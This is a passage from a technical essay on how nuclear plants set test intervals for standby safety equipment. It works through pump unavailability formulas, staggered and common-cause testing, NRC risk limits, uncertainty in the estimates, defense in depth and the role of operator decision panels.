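| Sequential: both pumps at about the same time | λ²T²/3 | 8 |
| Staggered: the second pump half an interval after the first | 5λ²T²/24 | 5 |

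With sequential tests, the probability that both pumps are down t hours after the tests is (λt)², which averages λ²T²/3 over the interval T. With staggered tests, one pump's last test was always half an interval before the other's, so the probability t hours after the more recent test is λt × λ(t + T/2). This averages 5λ²T²/24 over each half interval. Independent double failures are therefore 60 percent more likely with sequential tests than with staggered ones.

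Standard risk models use the independent formula unless the analyst changes it, so they slightly understate the risk at a plant that tests its pumps together. Outside the nuclear industry, the 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2023), guidance on functional safety, also treats synchronized and staggered tests of redundant equipment separately.

All three formulas leave out common-cause failures, such as both pumps seizing because of a bad batch of lubricant. A simple way to include them is to assume that a fixed share β of each pump's failures also disables the other pump. The common-cause term is then βλT/2, which grows in proportion to the interval, while the independent term grows with the square of the interval.

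The table shows how moving from monthly to quarterly tests affects the two pumps in the earlier example, assuming 5 percent of their failures have a shared cause. It leaves out test downtime and uses the formula for independent failures.

| | Monthly tests (730 hours) | Quarterly tests (2,190 hours) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given pump is down | 0.37% | 1.1% | 3 times |
| Both are down, independent faults | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 times |
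| Both are down, shared cause | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 times |
| Both are down, total | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 times |

The independent term rises ninefold, but it starts so low that the common-cause term still makes up 82 percent of the total after the change. In this model, the common-cause term is the larger of the two whenever β is greater than the unavailability of a single pump. Here β is 5 percent and a single pump's unavailability is 1.1 percent, so the common-cause term would still be larger even with a large error in β.

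The analyst must also update the common-cause term when the interval changes. The NRC warns about this, and NEI requires analysts to raise the term in proportion to the independent failures unless they can justify something else. In the example, an analyst who left the term at its monthly value would find that the chance of both pumps being down rises by 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, less than a quarter of the correct increase of 4.7 × 10⁻⁴.

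Staggering the tests of two components also cuts the probability of a common-cause failure roughly in half. NEI gives this probability as α₂Q with staggered tests and 2α₂Q/αₜ without staggering. Q is the unavailability of one component, α₂ is the fraction of failure events that disable both, and αₜ is a correction close to 1 when α₂ is small.

For example, when staff stagger quarterly tests of two pumps, they test one or the other about every six weeks. A fault that affects both pumps then goes unnoticed for half as long as if they tested both together, provided that staff who find one pump broken immediately check the other for the same fault.

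Suppose the operator switches from testing both pumps together every month to testing them together every quarter. The chance that both are down rises by a factor of 3.5, from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the operator staggers the quarterly tests, the chance rises to only 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 1.9. Staggering avoids about two-thirds of the increase without adding any tests. The NRC lists it among the measures an operator can offer to compensate for a longer interval.

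Staggering tests, for example by several weeks, also guards against repeated human error. A technician who misunderstands a procedure can disable both pumps if they are tested on the same afternoon. The NRC expects this kind of shared error to be significantly less likely with staggered tests.

The 2007 revision of NEI's manual lets operators in the frequency control program add or remove a requirement to stagger tests themselves. NEI recommends keeping the requirement unless the operator has a sufficient basis for its common-cause figures. This caution is justified because events that disable two pumps at once are rare, and one plant's records may contain none.

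To allow for errors in λ, NEI has analysts repeat the calculation with the standby failure rate tripled. In typical reliability data, the 95th percentile is about three times the average. Analysts must also triple the standby part of the common-cause term. For the two pumps on quarterly tests, the chance that both are down then rises about fourfold, to 2.7 × 10⁻³, because the independent term grows with the square of λ. An error in the failure rate therefore changes the result more for redundant pumps than for a single pump.

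### Tests that miss some faults

Few tests can reveal every fault. A test that runs a pump for ten minutes, for example, won't reveal a bearing that overheats after an hour. Test coverage, written c, is the share of dangerous faults that the test can reveal. The remaining faults stay hidden until a full inspection or overhaul, which takes place at a longer interval L. Each group of faults lasts for half of its own interval on average, so the formula becomes:

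average unavailability ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

Only the first term depends on the test interval. The next table uses the same pump, with a full inspection every two years.

| Test coverage | Unavailability, monthly tests | Unavailability, quarterly tests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37% | 1.1% | 3.0 times |
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 1.1 times |

Even at 90 percent coverage, the few faults that the monthly test misses contribute more unavailability than all the faults it can find, because they last 24 times as long. At 60 percent, the test interval hardly matters, and quarterly testing raises this pump's unavailability by only about a tenth. An operator could truthfully report that small increase even though the pump would be far less dependable than one with a good test. A better test or more frequent full inspections would improve it much more than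 keeping the monthly schedule.

According to the NRC's guide, analysts usually treat the faults that a routine test misses as negligible. For a single pump, this slightly overstates the effect of a longer interval, which is conservative. For two pumps, it can understate the effect, because the calculation multiplies their unavailabilities. With perfect tests, moving from monthly to quarterly testing adds 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to the chance of an independent double failure. If the tests detect only 90 percent of faults, it adds about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, because each pump is more likely to be down already with a fault its test cannot find. The guide asks operators to state which kinds of failure a test detects, and it allows pessimistic assumptions where detailed data would be costly to obtain.

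## From equipment reliability to accident frequency and its limits

In the earlier example, quarterly testing raises the chance that both pumps are down at once from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴. How much this adds to accident risk depends on how often the plant needs the pumps and on what else could cool the core without them. Suppose the normal supply fails once in ten years, either pump can replace it, and the other safeguards fail one time in a hundred. Then:

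ΔCDF = 0.1 × (6.7 × 10⁻⁴ − 2.0 × 10⁻⁴) × 0.01 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ per year

That is about one extra core damage accident in two million years of operation. The test interval affects only the term in brackets, but the result depends just as much on the other two numbers. If the other safeguards failed one time in 40, ΔCDF would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the same pumps and schedule.

### Putting the new interval into the model

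In a real PRA, the two pumps may appear in many accident sequences. The model breaks these into *cut sets*, combinations of events and failures that lead to core damage. One cut set in the example consists of the loss of the normal supply, a separate fault in each pump and the failure of the other safeguards. Another has a single common-cause failure in place of the two separate faults.

Under NEI's method, analysts list every component that only this test exercises. They check that the model includes the components and their common-cause failures, raise the failure probabilities to match the new interval, and run the model again. ΔCDF is the difference in core damage frequency between the two runs.

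Analysts also check whether the longer interval could make accidents start more often, since some valve failures can cause a loss of reactor coolant. If a result depends on staff repairing the tested equipment during the accident, for example by forcing open a stuck valve, analysts repeat the calculation assuming no repair.

The total should also cover fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and accidents during shutdown, but many plants lack full models for these. Where a full model is missing, analysts can argue that the effect is negligible or use a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation that shows the effect cannot exceed a stated size.

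To get ΔLERF, analysts also need the chance that each core damage sequence leads to a large early release. If that chance is one in ten for the pump sequence, ΔLERF is 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

### The NRC's limits

The limits for both measures are in Regulatory Guide 1.174, Revision 3, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). All figures in the table are per reactor per year.

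| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Very small; the NRC considers it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers it only if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | The NRC would not normally consider it |

An operator has to meet both sets of limits. With a one-in-ten chance of a large early release, the pump change is very small on both measures. If the chance were one in four, ΔLERF would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the operator would also have to show that the plant's total LERF is low enough. Even for a very small increase, the NRC expects an operator to look for ways to reduce risk if the plant's total CDF appears to be well above 10⁻⁴ or its total LERF well above 10⁻⁵.

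These limits use absolute numbers, so a large percentage increase can still count as very small. In Kim and colleagues' steam isolation valve example, the 38 percent increase amounted to only 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

Absolute limits also give safer plants more room to increase risk. A plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵ could request an increase of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which would nearly double its risk. A plant at 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ could not request the same increase, although it would raise that plant's risk by less than a tenth. This is sensible if the public's total exposure to risk is what matters, but it also lets a very safe plant gradually lose much of its advantage.

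### How the safety goals led to these numbers

The limits come from safety goals that the NRC developed after the Three Mile Island accident. Its advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a trial set in 1980, including a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history. The Commission adopted its final policy in 1986. The policy states that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and it sets two numerical objectives:

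- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC has endorsed, translates these into 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

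Checking a plant against these objectives directly would require modeling what happens to people outside the plant after a release. The NRC instead accepts CDF as a simpler measure for the cancer objective and LERF for the prompt-death objective. The staff used existing risk assessments to choose 10⁻⁵ as the LERF needed to meet the prompt-death objective without undue conservatism. A LERF of 10⁻⁵ meets the objective of 5 × 10⁻⁷ if an average person within a mile has at most a one-in-20 chance of dying in such a release, since 10⁻⁵ / 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

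The 1986 policy had already suggested a simple measure, keeping the frequency of a "large release" below 10⁻⁶ a year, but it didn't define the term. After years of trying to define it, the staff concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, introduced LERF in 1995.

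The Commission left a core-melt target out of its 1986 policy, but in 1990 it called a CDF of 10⁻⁴ "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". In the same decision, it said risk estimates were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. The limits therefore appear in guidance, and operators may propose another way of justifying a change.

The goals don't determine how much of the total a single change may use up. The limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for an increase in CDF are a tenth and a hundredth of the benchmark. The NRC chose to allow only small increases, rather than let operators drop any safeguard not needed for adequate protection of the public, because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

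The goals also cover only deaths. NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much land contamination can harm a society, but the Commission never added a goal for it. The Commission reconsidered after Fukushima and in 2013 chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance. An accident that contaminated a region after everyone had left would count toward CDF but not LERF.

### Firmer limits when the operator decides

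For intervals that operators change themselves under the surveillance frequency control program, NEI sets these limits:

| What the operator assesses | Limit on ΔCDF | Limit on ΔLERF |
|---|---|---|
| One interval change | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| All interval changes in the program together | 10⁻⁵, with total CDF below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶, with total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| A change assessed only by a bounding analysis | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

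An operator can therefore approve the pump change, which adds 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, but would need the NRC to consider a change that added 3 × 10⁻⁶.

When the NRC itself decides, "the lines between the regions are intentionally blurry". The agency wants room for judgment, and risk models are too approximate to distinguish reliably between an increase of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and one of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. An operator whose estimate is slightly over a line can argue that the estimate is pessimistic or that the change has benefits the model leaves out. The NRC examines such a request more closely and expects the operator to explain, among other things, what benefit the change brings and whether a smaller increase in risk would achieve the same purpose.

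For changes that operators approve themselves, the NRC treats the same numbers as firm limits, so an operator whose estimate exceeds them has not met the guidelines. The stricter treatment is reasonable, because an operator that wants a longer interval has an incentive to dismiss its own high estimate as too pessimistic. Firm limits will prevent operators from approving some harmless changes themselves, but they only have to apply to the NRC instead.

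### Tripling the failure rate

NEI requires analysts to repeat the calculation with the standby failure rate tripled, in case the original figure was too low. The chance that both pumps are down is then 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ with monthly tests and 2.7 × 10⁻³ with quarterly tests, so ΔCDF is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is more than four times the original estimate and twice the limit for a single change.

If the original estimate is below the limit, NEI still allows the operator to take the change to the plant's decision panel with qualitative reasons for accepting it. One possible reason is experience showing that similar equipment is no less reliable when tested less often. That would be persuasive if, for example, other plants had tested the same kind of pump quarterly for years.

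Another reason NEI suggests is that fewer tests keep the equipment in service for more of the time. This can help with a single pump, but it doesn't help with two pumps whose test dates are unrelated. If each test takes a pump out of service for τ hours, the chance that one pump is under test while the other has a hidden fault is:

2 × (τ/T) × (λT/2) = λτ

The test interval T cancels out. Fewer tests mean less time with one pump out of service, but the other pump is more likely to be broken during each test, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

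The operator could also test every two months. ΔCDF would then be about 9 × 10⁻⁷ even with the tripled failure rate, which is within the limit, and the schedule would save three-quarters as many tests as quarterly testing. If the plant currently tests both pumps together, it could instead test quarterly and stagger the tests. This would lower the original ΔCDF estimate to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ and the tripled-rate estimate to just over 10⁻⁶.

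The tripled-rate calculation therefore works as a warning, and the panel that decides whether to heed it consists of the operator's own specialists.

### Uncertainty in the estimate

The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a PRA. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers in the model, such as failure rates. Analysts give each number a probability distribution and compare the mean of the result with the limits.

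For redundant equipment, it is easy to get that mean wrong. The two pumps have the same unknown failure rate λ, so if it is higher than expected for one, it is higher for both. The chance of two separate faults depends on λ², and the average of λ² is larger than the square of the average λ. Analysts often describe failure rates with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. Its spread is usually given as an error factor (EF), the 95th percentile divided by the median. For this distribution:

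average of λ² / (average λ)² = e^(σ²), where σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

With an error factor of 3, the ratio is 1.6, and ΔCDF for the pump change is 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. With an error factor of 10, the ratio is 7.1 and ΔCDF is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the operator's limit, although the average failure rate is still 10⁻⁵ per hour. An analyst who puts only the average rate into the formula would miss this. The NRC therefore tells analysts to account for the shared rate or show that it doesn't matter to the decision.

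*Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as human error or common-cause failure. If another way of modeling common causes put their share of pump failures at 10 percent instead of 5 percent, ΔCDF would be 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC asks operators to show that reasonable alternatives like this would not significantly change the assessment. An alternative is reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original assumption's.

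*Completeness uncertainty* concerns what the model leaves out. Some omissions can be fixed, such as a missing model of accidents during shutdown, but others can't because no method exists to assess them explicitly in a PRA. The NRC's example is the effect of how well an organization performs. An operator can respond to omissions by extending the analysis, accepting stricter limits, showing that the missing risks are too small to matter, or designing the change so that it doesn't affect those risks.

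Tripling the failure rate covers only part of this uncertainty. It allows for a pump that fails more often than expected, but not for an accident sequence missing from the model. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee wrote in 1987 that risk assessment suffers from a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". But it believed that regulators and industry would decide more consistently with such estimates than without them, provided they left sufficient margins.

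### What makes a PRA acceptable

The NRC judges a PRA by whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. It looks at four aspects:

- **Scope:** the hazards and operating conditions that the model covers, such as fires or shutdown.
- **Level of detail:** whether the model can represent the change, which for a test interval means including the tested equipment.
- **Technical elements:** whether analysts used accepted methods correctly and made reasonable assumptions.
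- **Plant representation:** whether the model matches the plant as its owner built it and now runs it.

The NRC requires more of a model when a decision depends more heavily on its numbers. It has endorsed an industry standard for PRAs, which grades each part of a model by how detailed, realistic and specific to the plant it is. The middle grade, Capability Category II, represents current good practice and is enough for most purposes. Independent specialists review the model, and the operator must tell the NRC how it has dealt with any findings that remain open. In the frequency control program, NEI has analysts use any shortfall from Capability Category II to decide which extra calculations to run.

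The agency used to call this "PRA quality" or "technical adequacy". It settled on "acceptability" after a formal internal dissent documented inconsistent use of such terms, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2017), a meeting transcript. The more modest term is appropriate because a model can meet the standard for a particular decision and still give a figure that is off by a factor of several.

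Acceptability will matter more if the NRC adopts the licensing overhaul it proposed in July 2026. Besides the change to section 50.59, the overhaul would let operators propose risk-informed alternatives to acceptance criteria in existing rules, provided the alternatives keep the same level of safety. At a public meeting in August, the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026.

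### Whether small increases add up

A plant may change many intervals, each with a very small effect. To check the combined effect, NEI has analysts run the model with all the changed intervals at once. Adding the separate results could understate the total, because the model multiplies the probabilities of failures in the same sequence.

Suppose that, besides the pump change, a second change doubles the chance that the other safeguards fail, from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. Separately, the pump change adds 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the second change adds 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, which sum to 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. Together they add 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, about 70 percent more than the sum.

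About 21 changes the size of the pump change would use up the cumulative limit of 10⁻⁵, if they affected separate sequences. But the cumulative total leaves some risk out. Analysts don't count a change they justify by argument alone, or by a bounding analysis that puts its effect below 10⁻⁷. When they model a change, they can leave out its effect on any outside hazard or on shutdown risk if a bounding analysis puts that effect below 10⁻⁷. After the operator has updated the PRA with the new intervals, it may stop tracking changes that each added less than 5 × 10⁻⁸.

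The next table shows how many changes would bring the uncounted risk to 10⁻⁵ a year, which is the cumulative limit for the risk that analysts do count. It assumes that every change is as large as the rules permit and that the effects add.

| Risk left out of the cumulative total | Most that one change can add | Changes needed to reach 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Small modeled changes dropped after an update | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 200 |
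| Changes assessed only by a bounding analysis | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| Fire, earthquake, other outside hazards and shutdown, each bounded separately | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 |
| Changes justified by argument alone | No figure | Unknown |

The small changes dropped after an update are the least worrying. It would take 200 of them to add up to a concern, and their effect remains in the updated model, so it still counts toward the plant's total CDF.

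Changes assessed only by a bounding analysis never enter the model. It would take a hundred bounded effects just under the limit to add up to 10⁻⁵. That is a large number, and because bounding analyses are deliberately pessimistic, the true sum should be well below 10⁻⁵. Twenty-five changes could reach the same total if each had four such effects, but that is unlikely, since few changes would come close to the limit for all four hazards at once.

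The main weakness is that some changes are justified by argument alone. If the arguments are right, even hundreds of these changes would not raise risk significantly. If an argument is wrong, however, no calculation limits the size of the error, and ten mistakes that each hid an increase of 10⁻⁶ would together reach the cumulative limit. The danger is greatest when several such changes affect safeguards in the same accident sequence, because analysts never model their combined effect.

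When operators submit a change to the NRC, it asks them to list earlier approved or pending changes that are not yet in the model, along with the qualitative arguments for each and the equipment affected. If operators kept such a list for the intervals they change themselves, a reviewer could at least see when several arguments depended on the same backup equipment.

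## Weighing engineering judgment with the estimate

An operator whose ΔCDF and ΔLERF fall within the limits has met only one of five requirements. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC expects every change that relies on a risk estimate to satisfy these principles:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It leaves sufficient safety margins.
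4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects.

The estimate addresses only the fourth principle, and a very low result cannot make up for failing another. NEI considers the first principle met for interval changes because the tests themselves stay in the license. Meeting the principles on defense in depth and safety margins takes more justification. Defense in depth can protect against unforeseen failures, which no risk model includes.

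### Seven questions about defense in depth

The NRC divides a plant's protection into four layers: a sturdy design that keeps accidents from starting, equipment that prevents core damage, a containment that holds radioactive material in, and measures such as evacuation that protect people if some escapes. It gives operators seven things to check when a change might weaken a layer. Operators must address all seven and briefly explain why wherever the change has no effect. The table shows how the seven checks apply to testing the two standby pumps quarterly instead of monthly.

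| What the change should preserve | Effect of a longer test interval |
|---|---|
| A reasonable balance among the four layers | Hidden pump faults weaken the layer that prevents core damage |
| Reliance on equipment more than on plant programs | None, unless the operator promises extra inspections to make up for the missing tests |
| Redundancy, independence and diversity | The plant keeps both pumps but runs for longer with only one working |
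| Defenses against common-cause failure | Staff have fewer chances to find a shared defect in one pump before it disables the other |
| Several barriers to a radioactive release | Little for a pump; a containment valve with a hidden fault could leave a barrier open |
| Defenses against human error | Staff have fewer chances to make a mistake during a test, but less practice |
| The intent of the plant's design criteria | The hardware is unchanged, but the operator must show that a less reliable pump still serves their purpose |

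Testing the pumps quarterly instead of monthly reduces redundancy, raising the time the plant spends without two working pumps from about 2.6 to about 7.7 days a year. The NRC accepts some loss of redundancy if it is in proportion to how often the plant needs the system and how serious a failure would be.

The risk model only partly shows how a change affects common-cause failure, so the operator must also consider whether the change introduces a new shared cause, makes an existing one more likely, links the components in a new way or weakens an existing defense. A longer interval can weaken a defense, and an operator who also stops staggering the tests adds a link between the pumps.

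Southern Nuclear, a plant operator, also proposed letting operators make up for a weaker common-cause defense by lowering the plant's total risk in some other way, according to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, which records objections to the 2017 draft of the guide. The agency refused because lowering total risk would not make two pumps less likely to fail together. Under the fourth principle, however, a reduction in risk elsewhere can count.

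The NRC also says that risk results should not be the only basis for finding that the layers remain in balance. NEI relies on them more heavily in its manual, arguing that limiting the increases in both CDF and LERF would maintain the balance between preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences. The manual's sample form puts defense in depth in the part that the plant's risk engineer fills in, after the core damage and release figures. The manual dates from 2007, before the NRC expanded its guidance on defense in depth in 2018. An operator who treats the form as a complete checklist could end up using the risk estimate to judge defense in depth, even though the defense-in-depth review is meant to check that estimate.

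In response to a question from NEI in 2017, the NRC agreed that minor effects on several of the seven defense-in-depth considerations could together be significant. It revised the guide to say that a change is consistent with defense in depth if it has no significant effect on a single consideration "or" on all seven collectively. Read literally, the guide lets a change pass by meeting either condition, although the agency's reply shows that it meant to require both.

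### Safety margins between tests

The NRC considers safety margins sufficient if the plant still meets the applicable engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis. An operator can also propose new criteria that leave enough margin for uncertainty.

NEI argues that interval changes satisfy this principle because the equipment's design, the test method and the pass mark all stay the same. The principle is satisfied on the day of the test, but equipment can deteriorate before the next one. Suppose the safety analysis assumes that a pump delivers at least 500 gallons a minute, and wear can reduce its flow by 2 gallons a minute each month. With monthly tests, a pass mark of 502 ensures that the pump still delivers enough at the next test. With quarterly tests, the pass mark would have to rise to 506 to protect the margin.

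In a separate step, the manual requires the operator to document that the assumptions in the plant's licensing basis would still hold at the longest gap the new interval allows. If they would not, the operator can choose a shorter interval or a stricter pass mark.

### Evidence that the estimate leaves out

While analysts calculate the risk, the plant's engineers collect evidence that the calculation does not use or uses only indirectly. NEI lists what they should consider, and they are expected to add anything else they know about the equipment:

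- **Test history:** how the equipment has performed in past tests and in service, at this plant and elsewhere.
- **Manufacturer's advice:** how often the maker recommends maintenance.
- **Codes and standards:** the intervals in both the edition the plant has committed to follow and the current one. The operator must explain any departure from the edition it has committed to.
- **Environment:** whether the equipment works in harsh conditions.
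- **Early signs of common-cause failure:** whether frequent tests reveal deterioration before it affects several components.
- **Exercise:** whether the test itself keeps the equipment working, by spreading lubricant or cleaning electrical contacts.
- **Other tests:** whether staff also check the same equipment in another way.

The estimate assumes a constant failure rate, so it can understate the risk of a longer test interval for equipment that must be run regularly to keep working. It can also be too high if another test covers the same equipment. For example, if a monthly test of the whole cooling system also runs the pump, dropping the pump's own test may add very little risk.

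A short test history can mislead. Before an operator lengthens an interval for a second time, NEI requires at least three satisfactory tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months. A pump that develops faults three times as often as expected would still pass three quarterly tests in a row 82 percent of the time. The tests catch equipment that has become very unreliable, but passing them can't confirm the failure rate used in the model.

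Experience from other plants helps with this judgment. For example, the NRC suggests that an operator deciding which motor-operated valves to test less often could compare its risk results with those of similar plants.

The existing interval is weaker evidence of what is necessary than it may seem. Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, point out that test intervals came mainly from qualitative judgment. They see this as a reason to use risk models for intervals, since intervals rest on fewer established calculations than equipment design does. A panel should therefore ask for the reason behind the old interval rather than assume that a monthly test is necessary because the plant has always done it monthly.

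### The decision panel

The engineering evidence and the estimate go to the plant's decision panel. Under NEI's method, its core is a group that the plant already has for overseeing maintenance under a separate federal rule. A coordinator of surveillance tests and a specialist in the equipment join them. The sample form lists eight members:

- the managers of engineering, maintenance and operations
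- the risk engineer
- the coordinator of the maintenance rule program
- someone responsible for scheduling work
- the test coordinator
- the system manager or component engineer

The panel receives the engineers' findings, the effect of this change and of all changes so far, the results with a tripled failure rate, and any qualitative or bounding analysis. It also receives a recommendation on what to monitor. Under the sample charter, the panel first checks that the presenters followed the right path through the procedure.

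The panel can approve the interval, approve it with comments that the staff must resolve first, or refuse it, which leaves the old interval in place. It can also phase in a change, for example by moving a monthly test to quarterly before trying half-yearly. NEI recommends considering this for equipment that matters most to risk, and whenever an operator wants to skip a step in the usual sequence of intervals. The NRC also expects slower adoption when the analysis is more uncertain and the change affects equipment across much of the plant.

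### When the estimate passes and the tripled rate fails

The two pumps are a difficult case for the panel. Their estimated ΔCDF is within the 10⁻⁶ limit for a single change, but about twice that limit when the failure rate is tripled. NEI still lets the operator present the quarterly interval to the panel, along with reasons to be confident in it.

The panel's main question should be whether the higher failure rate is plausible. Suppose both pumps have passed every monthly test for five years, 120 tests in all. The chance of a record this clean is 42 percent if the model's rate is right, and 7 percent if the true rate is three times that. The record therefore favors the model's rate by about six to one, which is helpful but far from conclusive. It also doesn't show how the pumps behave after standing idle for three months.

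Records from plants that already test quarterly would be much better. Thirty similar pumps tested quarterly for ten years would produce 1,200 results. About 26 of those tests would find a failure at the model's rate, and more than 75 at the tripled rate. A panel could settle the question with these records, but not if it heard only that industry experience has been good.

NEI also lets the operator argue that fewer tests mean fewer accidental reactor trips. The panel should ask for a figure for this benefit too. Quarterly testing means 16 fewer tests a year across the two pumps. If one test in 1,000 trips the reactor, and one trip in 100,000 leads to core damage, core damage frequency falls by 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The tripled-rate estimate is over the limit by about 10⁻⁶ a year, so this benefit would offset only about a sixth of the excess.

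Without good records from elsewhere, the sensible decision is to phase in the change. The plant could first test every two months, which is within the limit even at the tripled rate, and collect results. NEI's minimum of three clean tests does not apply to a phased schedule, so the panel would have to decide what evidence it wants before moving to quarterly tests.

### When no model covers the equipment

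A risk model can include equipment indirectly, as part of a larger system. So when equipment doesn't appear in the plant's model, the analyst using NEI's method first checks whether its failure could help start an accident, whether the model includes it as a means of preventing core damage or a large early release, and whether another system in the model depends on it. If none of these is true, the analyst can exclude the equipment when assessing accidents that begin inside the plant. The analyst then repeats the check for fires, earthquakes, other outside hazards and shutdown.

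For some hazards, many plants have only a simpler study. For example, a seismic margin analysis checks whether a chosen set of equipment could bring the reactor to a safe state after a strong earthquake, but it gives no accident frequency. So the analyst can report only whether the equipment whose testing or monitoring interval would change is in that set.

If the analyst is confident that the overall effect is negligible or zero, the proposal can go to the panel on argument alone. If the argument is not strong enough, the analyst must do a bounding analysis or extend the model.

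Argument alone is enough for equipment that plays no part in preventing or containing an accident, since a calculation would add nothing. It is harder to judge equipment that matters in ways neither ΔCDF nor ΔLERF measures. Suppose a spray system is needed mainly a day after the core is damaged, when it limits how much radioactive material eventually leaves the containment. A fault in it would not cause core damage, and the release would come too late to count as early, so both measures would be close to zero for almost any test interval. The main protection against testing the system too rarely would then be the defense-in-depth question about barriers, which the panel would have to answer entirely by judgment.

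A stricter default would help in such cases. According to the NRC, operators in programs that sort equipment by its importance to safety generally treat an item as important unless compelling evidence shows that it is not. NEI's method requires confidence that the effect is negligible but does not define how strong the evidence must be.

### Can the operator's own staff judge it fairly?

The panel consists of the operator's own specialists, some of whom review their own work. On NEI's sample form, the equipment specialist prepares the qualitative analysis, the risk engineer prepares the calculation, and people in both roles then sit on the panel. The managers of maintenance and work scheduling also gain directly from having fewer tests.

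The money at stake is modest for a nuclear plant. Kee and Johnson put the savings from longer intervals at up to $250,000 a year for a site with two reactors, if the operator can recover all the labor costs. Maintaining the risk model costs such a site about $1 million a year. They say owners find the savings hard to see unless they can cut staff. The financial pressure on any one decision is therefore probably weak, although it always favors longer intervals.

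The best reply to the criticism is that the panel members know the equipment. An outside reviewer is unlikely to know that a particular pump sticks after a humid summer, and the operations manager has to run the plant with whatever the panel approves. The NRC can also audit the records, but only after the decision, and the audit is limited by the reasons the panel wrote down. Someone other than the author of each analysis could present the case against it with little extra effort.

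### No rule for weighing argument against numbers

According to the NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process for Emergent Issues* (2014), Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office) asked in 2004 for guidance on when to shut a plant down, after severe corrosion of the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The auditors wanted the guidance to state which safety factors to consider, how much weight to give each and how to judge the quality of the evidence.

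The NRC decided to document each input and the factors that drove the decision, rather than assign weights to the inputs. It reasoned that inputs can be so different that a formal method of combining them is hard to develop. Regulatory Guide 1.174 takes the same approach to changes that operators request.

Fixed weights would probably make these decisions worse. Nobody has a sound basis for saying that a clean test record should count for, say, 30 percent of a decision, and an operator could adjust the more subjective scores to get the total it wanted. The five principles also remove some of the need for weighting, because a change must satisfy each of them, and strength on one cannot offset failure on another.

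The same difficulty arises within a single principle, as with the two pumps, where one calculation passes and another fails. Good records let a reviewer follow the panel's reasoning, but two careful panels could still reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. The NRC has partly dealt with this for emergencies by listing warning signs, any one of which can justify asking whether a plant should shut down. These include seriously weakened defense in depth, the loss of a structural safety margin and a core damage frequency of around 10⁻³ a year. A similar list for test intervals could identify arguments that are never enough on their own, such as a short test record when the tripled-rate calculation fails.

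### How precisely to define defense in depth

Industry and the NRC have disagreed over how much of this judgment to write down. In 2016 the Commission told its staff to describe defense in depth in precise language, so that reviewers would apply it consistently. It also decided against a formal agency-wide definition with criteria for how much defense in depth is enough, according to NEI's comments on the draft guide.

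The draft called the seven items "factors". NEI considered that too prescriptive, and the NRC agreed to call them "considerations". NEI also wanted to delete the item on design criteria, because the regulations already cover those criteria and nobody had defined their "intent". The NRC kept it because it thought an operator should understand how a change affects the criteria as well as whether it breaks a rule.

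A more important dispute was over whether engineering analysis should supplement risk results. The draft said it should where appropriate. NEI proposed wording that relied on the risk results and the insights drawn from them and left out traditional engineering analysis. The NRC declined because a risk model may not fully address "the unknown unknowns".

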